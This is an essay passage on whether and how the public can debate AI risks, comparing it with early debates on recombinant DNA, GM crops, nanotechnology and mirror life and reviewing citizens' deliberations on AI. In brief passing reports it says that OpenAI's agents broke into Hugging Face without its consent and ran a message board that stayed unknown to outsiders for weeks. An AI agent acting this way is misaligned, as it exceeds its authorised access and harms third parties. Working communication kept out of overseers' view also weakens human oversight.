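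American companies have often invoked competition with China to seek government money or oppose regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety testing claimed on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the same argument in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations".

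Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, but there is much weaker evidence that China's government is racing to do so. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched the hacking ability of an American model from five months earlier. Transformer points out, however, that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and that the government has not gathered computing power for a single large project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may yet feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Transformer also describes a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said that Washington's 2025 plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it hard to argue for safety measures in China. That is one person's account, but it fits the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh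 predicted.

### Warnings as advertising

Warning about AI can be profitable, contrary to what Joy claimed, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful. Grba (2025) argues that speculation about superintelligence fuels corporate rhetoric. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate in which some people are sincerely alarmed and others are thinking of revenue, though the same person can have both motives.

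Motives are hard to see, so it is more practical to ask what the person giving a warning stands to lose by it and whether anyone can check it. Altman's claim about China would have brought OpenAI money if the officials had believed him, and he apparently gave them no way to verify it. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, though it also got enormous publicity. Epoch AI later confirmed about half of what the company had said about the model. People have more reason to believe a warning that passes both tests, though it may still be good advertising.

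Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm even when they are sincere. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that such warnings draw attention and resources away from people whom AI is already hurting, for example through workplace surveillance. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes and no less worried about present harms. The experiments could not measure whether legislators, who have limited time, drop one subject for the other.

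### Did the warnings speed AI up?

From the start, talking about intelligent machines may have encouraged people to build them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that Turing's writing on whether computers could think had probably provoked some of the early work on learning machines.

The evidence is better for DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Legg had long worried about superintelligence. That summer he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in San Francisco, where they hoped to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund the institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first important investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested, partly to have some influence over the safety of its work. Google bought the company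 in 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May, he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They announced OpenAI in December. The email, which became public through a lawsuit, records what Altman told Musk at a time when he also wanted Musk's money. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but his account fits the earlier documents.

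The pattern then repeated. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's rapid progress left to found Anthropic, as Transformer notes, and Anthropic now makes some of the world's most capable models.

The documents show that people who feared AI helped choose who would build it, introduced founders to investors and gave at least two companies a reason to exist. The documents cannot show how much later the same capabilities would have arrived otherwise. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and within months Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for the winners' tiny company. In 2017, Google's researchers published the design that GPT models use. Large companies therefore had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. OpenAI may still have brought the chatbot boom forward by one or several years, because Google had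 similar models but was slow to release them. That is a guess, as is any estimate of how much safety research the warnings added.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In 2019 OpenAI tried to warn people about a model before releasing it in full. It had trained GPT-2 on the text of about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue almost any opening with a page of fairly coherent prose. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. It said people could use the full version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam automatically. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and hoped to start a discussion about when AI researchers should hold back their work.

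OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that people could study the effects of each before the next:

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Other groups replicated GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI to release the full model, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own full-size model, which they said performed about as well. They had used roughly $50,000 of computing. They argued that their work was easy to repeat and that researchers needed such models to detect fake text. OpenAI had been alone in having the full capability for a little over six months, about the same as the open-weight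 lag in 2026.

OpenAI and its partners studied GPT-2 while it was being released in stages. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news articles. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so withholding the full version gave readers little protection. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that it was not reliable enough to use alone. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

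Critics accused OpenAI of spreading fear to get publicity, and newspapers wrote far more about GPT-2 than they would have about an ordinary release. Some academics objected that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. The lack of misuse suggests OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, though nine months is a short time, and spammers may have had cheaper methods. Its worry about automated false text was sound for later, better models.

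The episode was a partial success as a public debate. The decision on whether to release the full GPT-2 model stayed open for months, and people learned relevant things in that time. But OpenAI chose the research partners and made every decision itself, and two graduates then made its last decision almost irrelevant by using cloud computing to build a similar model. The next year, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model. It now had both safety and commercial reasons to keep a model closed, and outsiders could no longer tell which mattered more.

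### What silence costs

Keeping quiet can give a secret away. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had published about the splitting of uranium atoms. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British researchers in the field had stopped publishing. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, which began later that year. Historians doubt that the letter was decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project.

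Secrecy about details sometimes works better. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. The missing measurement attracted no attention, unlike the silence of the whole field. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

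Secrecy also limits the decision to insiders. Hardly any members of Congress knew about the bomb. In July 1945, Szilard and about seventy other scientists on the project signed a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They were well informed and the decision was still open, but the petition had to go through official channels and never reached President Truman. The scientists could not appeal to the public, because the public did not know the bomb existed.

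Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power comes mainly from access to secrets. AI companies are similarly tempted to restrict information for their own benefit. OpenAI knew about its agents' message board for weeks before anyone outside the company could ask whether the test should continue.

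In December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, the researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people worried about AI had said too little about the most obvious remedy, slowing it down, and had dismissed it as impossible after very little thought. She pointed out that societies have held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering, without a world government or perfect agreement. There are also many options between a global ban and doing nothing, such as individuals choosing not to work on the riskiest projects.

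Grace also questioned the idea of an AI race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains something. But if whoever builds a dangerous AI is likely to lose control of it, each country does better by not building it, whatever its rival does, so it is more useful to convince both countries of the danger. This argument depends on the danger being large, because a government that puts the chance of disaster at 1% may still prefer to race. Others feared that a campaign for a slowdown would turn AI companies against safety researchers.

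By then, the fear of attention hazards was a poor reason for silence. A discussion of how to slow AI down contains almost nothing that would help someone build it. At most, people could learn from it that AI was valuable, and about a hundred million people had learned that from ChatGPT within two months of its launch.

### What a public debate needs to know

People can debate a dangerous capability without learning how to use it. To judge whether Kimi K3.1 Pro should have been released, they needed to know how often it succeeded in simulated attacks, how little each success cost, and that nobody could recall its weights. They did not need the commands it ran. People also need to know who will make the decision and when, what safeguards exist and how they have failed, and who would gain from each outcome. This information may embarrass a company, but none of it helps an attacker much.

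The public can debate the risks of AI without seeing model weights, working exploits, the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, or instructions for training a model to have a dangerous ability. Independent testers need some of this material, because otherwise the public would have to rely on the developer's own claims. Testers can examine it in confidence and publish their conclusions, as long as the developer cannot suppress those it dislikes.

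Some warnings about AI are difficult to give because they also inform the people who would misuse it. Pensioners need to know that a caller who sounds like their grandchild may be a fraudster, but the same warning tells fraudsters that imitating voices works. If only one company has the technology, it can tell the banks first and the public a few weeks later, once the banks have changed their checks. If criminals are already using it, the delay protects only the company.

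## What early public debates about other technologies achieved

In 1974, the biologists who first learned to combine DNA from different organisms publicly warned of its risks. Genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and "mirror" bacteria later prompted early debates too. How much each debate achieved depended on how far the technology had spread, who took part, what they knew and which decision was still open.

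### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Nobody knew whether such experiments would hurt anyone. Only a few laboratories could do them, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

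In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. A few lawyers and sixteen journalists also attended, but no one represented the general public. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. That left little but laboratory safety to discuss, and within four days the scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where they suspected a higher risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, turned their plan into guidelines in June 1976.

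The narrow agenda made agreement easier, but it left out questions that other people might have asked first, such as whether scientists should alter living things at all and who would make money from it.

The wider public joined the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for this research. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held two hearings before overflowing crowds. The first took place on the day the NIH released its guidelines. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that the NIH considered more dangerous. It also set up a board of residents to examine the question.

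The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None of them had done biological research, Cambridge Day reports. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977, they unanimously told the council that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

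Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a fierce opponent of the research, first tried to extend the ban by another 90 days but got 30, Dalton reported at the time in *DNA, Eventually*. The council had split almost evenly in July, but in February it voted unanimously, with Vellucci in favor, to adopt almost all the board's recommendations. Some of the additions protected the people who would be exposed first. Laboratory technicians got seats on the committees overseeing the work, and everyone doing it had to have specific safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine.

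This debate passed all three tests of usefulness. How far the board members judged the science for themselves is less clear. Cambridge Day attributes the result partly to existing data and partly to the more polished case made by supporters of the research. Still, the board members spent a hundred hours on the question, which few voters ever do.

The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months in all. The city could stop experiments only within its borders, and according to Gizmodo, the controversy led a young Harvard biologist, Tom Maniatis, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York State.

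The feared epidemics never came. The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in the late 1970s, and its director at the time, Donald Fredrickson, writes in his memoir that the controversy wound down in 1979–81. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The early fears now look exaggerated, but acting on them did little lasting damage, because the authorities could relax the rules as the evidence improved.

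### GM Nation?

Britain debated genetically modified (GM) crops at a later stage. By 2003 American farmers had grown them for seven years, and British supermarkets had sold GM tomato purée and then withdrawn it. But no British farmer was growing GM crops commercially, and the government had not yet decided whether to allow it. That summer the government held GM Nation?, a national debate. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the official aim, which was to inform the government about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

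The debate began with six regional events meant to prompt smaller local meetings. Estimates of how many local meetings followed range from 400 to 700. The Open University reports that people returned about 37,000 feedback forms, on paper or through the website, and that most meetings ignored the official video because it was dull. The steering group included supporters, opponents and undecided people. The New Statesman (2003) put the cost at £500,000 and judged the exercise impressive in scale but flawed as a consultation.

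Anyone could come to the meetings or send in a form, so most of those who took part already cared about GM crops. More than half of the forms said that Britain should never grow them. To find out how typical these answers were, the official evaluators compared over 36,000 forms with a representative survey (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*). Opponents outnumbered supporters in the survey too, but many more of its respondents were undecided or saw both sides. The forms therefore reflected which way public opinion leaned but overstated how strongly. One of the evaluators, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2004) that it was a mistake to confuse interested parties with the public.

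The organisers had foreseen part of this problem and separately recruited ten small groups of people who had not been involved in the issue. Each group met, spent two weeks learning about GM crops in its own way, and met again. By the end, the members saw more value in some possible uses, such as medicines, but were also more worried about the risks, particularly how little anyone knew about the long-term effects. So the opposition did not come only from activists, though ten small groups cannot show how the whole country would have reacted to the same information.

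The public debate probably did not change the government's decision on GM crops. The government had promised only to publish a response. In October 2003, scientists reported the results of three years of field trials. The weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape had done more harm to wildlife than ordinary methods, while those used with GM maize had done less. In March 2004 ministers refused the beet and the rape and approved the maize with conditions. They justified this decision with the trial results and could have made it without the public debate. The manufacturer withdrew the maize a few weeks later, saying that the conditions made it unprofitable.

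They may also have known that an unpopular approval would lose them votes, but that sort of influence leaves no record. The evaluators later wrote a paper on this problem, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005).

### Nanotechnology and "upstream" engagement

In *See-through Science* (2004), written for the British think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued that the GM debate had come too late. They wanted public engagement to move "upstream", to when researchers and funders are still choosing what to work on. If officials wait until a product needs approval, they ask people only whether it is safe. Earlier, people can also ask who needs the technology, who will control it and whether something else would be better.

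Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few millionths of a millimetre across, seemed ideal for testing early public debate. A few products, such as sunscreens, already contained particles this small, but most uses were still in laboratories and most people had never heard of the technology. This unfamiliarity also made debate difficult, because people first had to learn about the technology, and information does not affect everyone in the same way.

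In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) tested this on 1,862 American adults. Some read a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits, and the others got no information. All then said whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The researchers had also measured participants' values, such as how much they admired private enterprise and how much they cared about equality.

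About 80% of the participants in an experiment on nanotechnology had heard little or nothing about it, yet 90% had an opinion on it from the start. Participants who read about nanotechnology were more divided than those who read nothing. Among the readers, those who valued individual freedom and accepted hierarchy thought more highly of the benefits, while those who valued equality and community worried more about the risks. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, so some expected support to grow as knowledge spread. The experiment suggests instead that people who like technology in general are more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

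*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two further studies by the same team. In one, the arguments came from fictional experts. People tended to agree with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. But when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides, the views of groups with different values moved closer together. In the other, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they mentioned. Emphasising that it could protect people from dangers such as arsenic in groundwater made participants think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

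In *Deliberating the Risks of Nanotechnologies* (2009), Pidgeon, Barbara Harthorn and colleagues used a different method and got a more encouraging result. They held four half-day workshops, two in Britain and two in the United States. In each country, one group discussed uses in energy and the other uses in health. Participants talked more about benefits than risks, and the British and Americans differed less than the researchers had expected. The type of use mattered more than nationality, as people in both countries liked the energy applications considerably better than those in health and human enhancement. Participants also asked who would benefit and whether companies and governments deserved trust.

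The two studies are compatible. Kahan's participants read a few paragraphs alone and gave an overall verdict, much as newspaper readers do, while Pidgeon's spent hours discussing particular uses with other people. Four workshops are too few to show whether opinions divided along cultural lines, so they cannot prove that discussion prevents such division. But together with the study of fictional experts, they suggest discussing one use at a time and finding witnesses with different outlooks on each side. Kahan and Rejeski were themselves cautious, because a survey with invented experts is very different from a real controversy.

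Upstream engagement had some effect on research funding. In 2008 one of Britain's research councils held public workshops before funding work on nanotechnology in medicine, and the results influenced which projects it asked for. But nanotechnology covers everything from sunscreen to computer chips, and nobody was going to make a single decision about all of it, so most of the discussions had no decision to inform.

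### Mirror life

*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, published by Asimov Press, describes how more than 30 scientists from ten countries warned in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, which did not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which could be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium as it spread through people, crops and wildlife.

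Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that some of those who signed the warning about mirror life had worked towards creating it before deciding against it. They knew of nobody still trying, and estimates put the first mirror organism ten to thirty years away. A debate could hardly start earlier and still be about a recognisable danger.

The debate about mirror life has had some results. By February 2026 several American funders had refused to support attempts to create it, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, though none was in force. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could make a mirror organism. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for creating one. This funding ban appears in a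 footnote to a policy mainly about experiments that make germs more dangerous. It does not forbid privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal grants must report such work every year. Mirror life still did not exist in November, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

Almost all the participants have been scientists, officials and funders. When the British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting on mirror life in January 2025, all twelve attendees were experts (Government Office for Science, *Mirror life*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. The American policy, however, encourages universities to put local residents on their review committees, somewhat as Cambridge did.

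The participants' knowledge is uneven. Those at the British meeting concluded that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life was created, which is an example of the information problem. David Perrin, a biochemist, thinks the danger is overstated. He said in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Computer simulations suggest that few would. Scientists can settle some of this safely by testing immune cells and antibiotics on individual mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such experiments.

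They also disagree about where research should stop. Nearly everyone opposes making a mirror bacterium, but some would like to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could make useful drugs. Others think this is too large a step towards a living mirror cell. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments can't wait for clear warning signs, because the first successful experiment may be impossible to contain. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and runs a company that works on mirror proteins, wants research to stop well short of a bacterium for the same reason.

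Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because nobody was close to creating mirror bacteria and, as Oehm points out, they would not be very useful anyway. It will be harder if a company finds that the best way to make a profitable drug is to take one of the disputed steps.

### Forgotten failures

People who favour early debate often mention Asilomar. A sceptic could answer that they remember Asilomar because it went well and have forgotten the early debates that led nowhere.

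Some early warnings and debates about other technologies appear to have had little effect. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, in the journal Science. Ireland reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. There was also an early debate about GM food, now forgotten. In 1995 researchers at Lancaster University predicted that GM food would run into serious trouble with the public. With an environmental group, the Green Alliance, they held three meetings with regulators, industry and campaigners, which found serious problems in the way Britain regulated GM food, according to the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme (1999). The predicted trouble still came a few years later. Experts also opposed leaded petrol as early as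 1925.

Four well-known cases therefore cannot show how often early debate succeeds. The bias can also hide successes, because when a debate prevents a disaster, people remember only the inconvenience. If recombinant bacteria could have caused an epidemic and the precautions prevented it, the history of the 1970s would look much the same as it does now.

An early debate about mirror cells failed in 1992, when nobody could have come close to building one. There was no experiment to stop and no decision for funders to make. By the time of a later warning in 2024, chemists had made enough of the parts for funders to have something definite to refuse. The later warning also came with a long technical report, and some of its signatories were giving up their own research goals. Afterwards a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, continued the discussion with further meetings and asked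 the US National Academies to hold a workshop. The danger was the same in both years, which suggests that a warning can come too early if nobody is responsible for returning to it.

### What helped, and whether AI has it

The more successful debates had some practical advantages, and a new AI capability has only some of them. Nanotechnology is too varied for a single description, but the other cases can be set beside AI:

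| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | GM crops in Britain, 2003 | Mirror life, 2026 | A new AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small number of laboratories | Seed companies | Nobody yet | A few companies, then many more |
| Who paid | Mainly public funders | Companies | Mainly public funders | Companies |
| What it needed | Secure laboratories | Seeds and fields | Laboratories and specially made molecules | Computing centres to train a model, a file to copy it |
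| Decision still open | Which experiments to allow | Whether farmers could grow the crops | Which steps to fund | Whether and how to release the model |

Berg's letter could reach every relevant laboratory because there were so few. Developers are also few when only the leading ones have an AI capability, and their managers could meet in one room. But the Asilomar conference took place seven months after the letter. That is at least as long as open-weight models lagged behind the leading models in 2026, so an AI conference on the same timetable might begin after someone had published the weights of a model with the capability under discussion.

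Public funding matters because a funder can attach conditions without a new law. A laboratory that ignored the NIH could lose its grants, and under the 2026 American policy an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government can't control them by threatening to withdraw funding. Cambridge is a better precedent for AI than Asilomar because a city ordinance binds everyone working in the city, including private companies.

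Harvard also needed a building, which people could see and refuse to permit. Mirror life would need long pieces of mirror DNA, and one proposal is to limit what companies that make DNA to order may sell. Officials and even neighbours can similarly object to the computing centres that train frontier models, though the company can then go elsewhere, as Maniatis did. Once a model exists, a copy of it needs no special building.

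With mirror life, it is unusually easy to give up the dangerous thing and keep the useful one. Drug companies can work with mirror molecules without ever making a mirror bacterium. This is the condition that AI meets least well, because skill at breaking into networks is much harder to separate from skill at programming and at finding flaws to repair. Moonshot tried to train a model without material on cyberattacks, but this had only a modest effect. People debating a model with these skills must therefore weigh real losses on both sides, as they had to with GM crops, and can expect more disagreement than the biologists had over mirror life.

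A debate also needs somebody who has agreed to act on it. The Cambridge council appointed its board, stopped the experiments while the board worked, and voted within weeks of its verdict. GM Nation? involved thousands more people, but its participants were promised only a reply. OpenAI invited discussion about GPT-2 but kept every decision to itself. Nothing about AI prevents a company or a legislature from making a firmer promise, but one city's moratorium would not stop a rival in another country.

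## What citizens conclude after studying AI

The residents who advised Cambridge on recombinant DNA spent a hundred hours on the question. In recent years researchers and companies have run shorter exercises on AI, in which ordinary people studied and discussed the technology for between five hours and four days. The participants' conclusions about chatbots and public services are fairly clear, but hardly anyone has asked such a group about the AI abilities that worry experts most.

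### How these exercises work

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls by the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. In October 2023 the lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a forum on how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

1. The polling company YouGov questioned 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in joining an online discussion.
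2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the discussion and put the other 1,502 in a control group.
3. The participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
4. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was rude.
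5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Discussions and panels alternated.
6. The participants and the control group answered the survey again.

The control group answers the same questions twice without studying or discussing anything in between. If support for a proposal rises from 50% to 58% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, something other than the discussion, such as a news story, probably caused five of the eight points. Answering a survey twice can also change people's answers. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed the data from this forum and found that the control group's answers had moved slightly closer together by the second survey.

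Of those invited to the discussion, 39% (1,545 people) took part, while 74% of the control group (1,108 people) completed both surveys. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more curious than those who drop out, or easier to persuade. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education, but this can't correct for a difference in curiosity.

In a citizens' assembly, members write recommendations together and may propose something the organisers never thought of. The organisers choose members by a lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population. According to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), the members first learn about the issue, then hear from people with different views, and finally deliberate and vote on proposals. A deliberative poll is better for measuring changes in opinion, because it records what each person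 thinks at the end.

### Chatbots and AI agents

Participants in the 2023 forum had a somewhat better opinion of AI afterward. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, where the change was largest. They also learned about its faults, and the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in both the United States and Spain. The views of people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved closer together.

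Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 more in control groups. Most participants liked the idea of agents but wanted to stay in control of them. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks on its own if they could not see what it was doing.

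In November 2025 Stanford held a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and the AI developer Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask its user before finalising anything.

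The participants reached these conclusions while companies were still deciding how agents should behave, so the timing was good. But the conclusions are about what an agent owes its user. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not their user and had no chance to approve or refuse what they did.

The companies that joined the forum can apply its conclusions to their own products but don't have to. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Her response was favorable, but it isn't evidence that the forum changed anything. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

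### AI in Norwegian public services

A Norwegian poll had a stronger design and no company backing. The Research Council of Norway funded the project, and *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The poll took place in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT launched and before Norwegian authorities were using AI for decisions about individuals.

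The researchers drew about 24,000 people from the population register and recruited 207 of them. Of these, 118 discussed AI, and the other 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*). Both groups read a briefing, talked to strangers and questioned experts during a five-hour event, so the experience of taking part can't explain a difference between them.

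The participants rated their support for three uses of AI from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support). The averages were:

| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

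Support for each use rose by almost a point in the AI group but hardly changed in the control group. Parole remained the least popular use, so people still distinguished between low-stakes uses, such as meetings, and high-stakes ones.

Participants in the AI group also rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards, and Arnesen links their greater support to this knowledge. The experiment shows that the event raised both support and self-rated knowledge, but it can't show that the knowledge increased support, since people may also have found the experts reassuring.

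In the small groups that studied GM crops for Britain's national debate, learning more made people more worried about the risks. Whether learning about a technology raises support for it probably depends on the facts about that technology.

About 61% of the Norwegian participants had higher education, compared with 37% of the people the researchers had drawn. Arnesen and colleagues got almost the same results when they weighted the answers by age, sex and county, but the weights did not correct for education.

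### Colorado's AI law

In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll about an actual law, Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covered algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that make or use such systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

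Those duties were still open to change. In the same month, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, assembled a group of experts from industry, civil rights and privacy to rework the act in private. The group unanimously agreed on a plan in March 2026 (Mondaq's *Colorado working group agree on fix for controversial Colorado AI Act*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the state's Chamber of Commerce, which often oppose each other, both supported a new bill in May, though critics objected to the secrecy (Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026)).

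The new law drops companies' duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on existing discrimination laws instead. Companies that use these systems no longer have to write a detailed risk policy or a long impact assessment, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

It is unclear how much the poll influenced any of this. It took place while the decision was still open, but the governor had also asked other people for advice. Unlike the 254 randomly selected citizens, his advisory group could offer him the support of organisations that might otherwise have fought the bill.

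### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss university EPFL, with the University of Geneva, held a citizens' assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they selected the members. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. From these, 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of them volunteered for the four days. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and a little less right-wing, so the organisers used a weighted lottery to choose 40 who resembled the population more closely.

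The members spent the first day learning about AI. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, without using AI. They wanted a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for workers who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master".

In the survey before the assembly, 81% of respondents were very or extremely worried about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members included fighting cybercrime in one of their five issues but did not make loss of control a separate issue. They may have thought other matters more urgent, or doubted that Switzerland could do much about foreign developers. They also had only four days to cover all of AI. The survey cannot explain their choice, because people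 answered it before they studied the subject.

EPFL published the proposals in February 2026. A university can't create a federal office, so the result depends on politicians who did not commission the assembly.

### The questions that remain unasked

None of these exercises asked people whether developers should pause, whether a company should be allowed to publish the weights of a model that can break into networks, or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Most were about products and services that people already used or soon would. The same is true of 36 British workshops in 2025, in which 281 people judged two AI tools for public services, one of them for social workers (Nesta's *Public AI assurance*).

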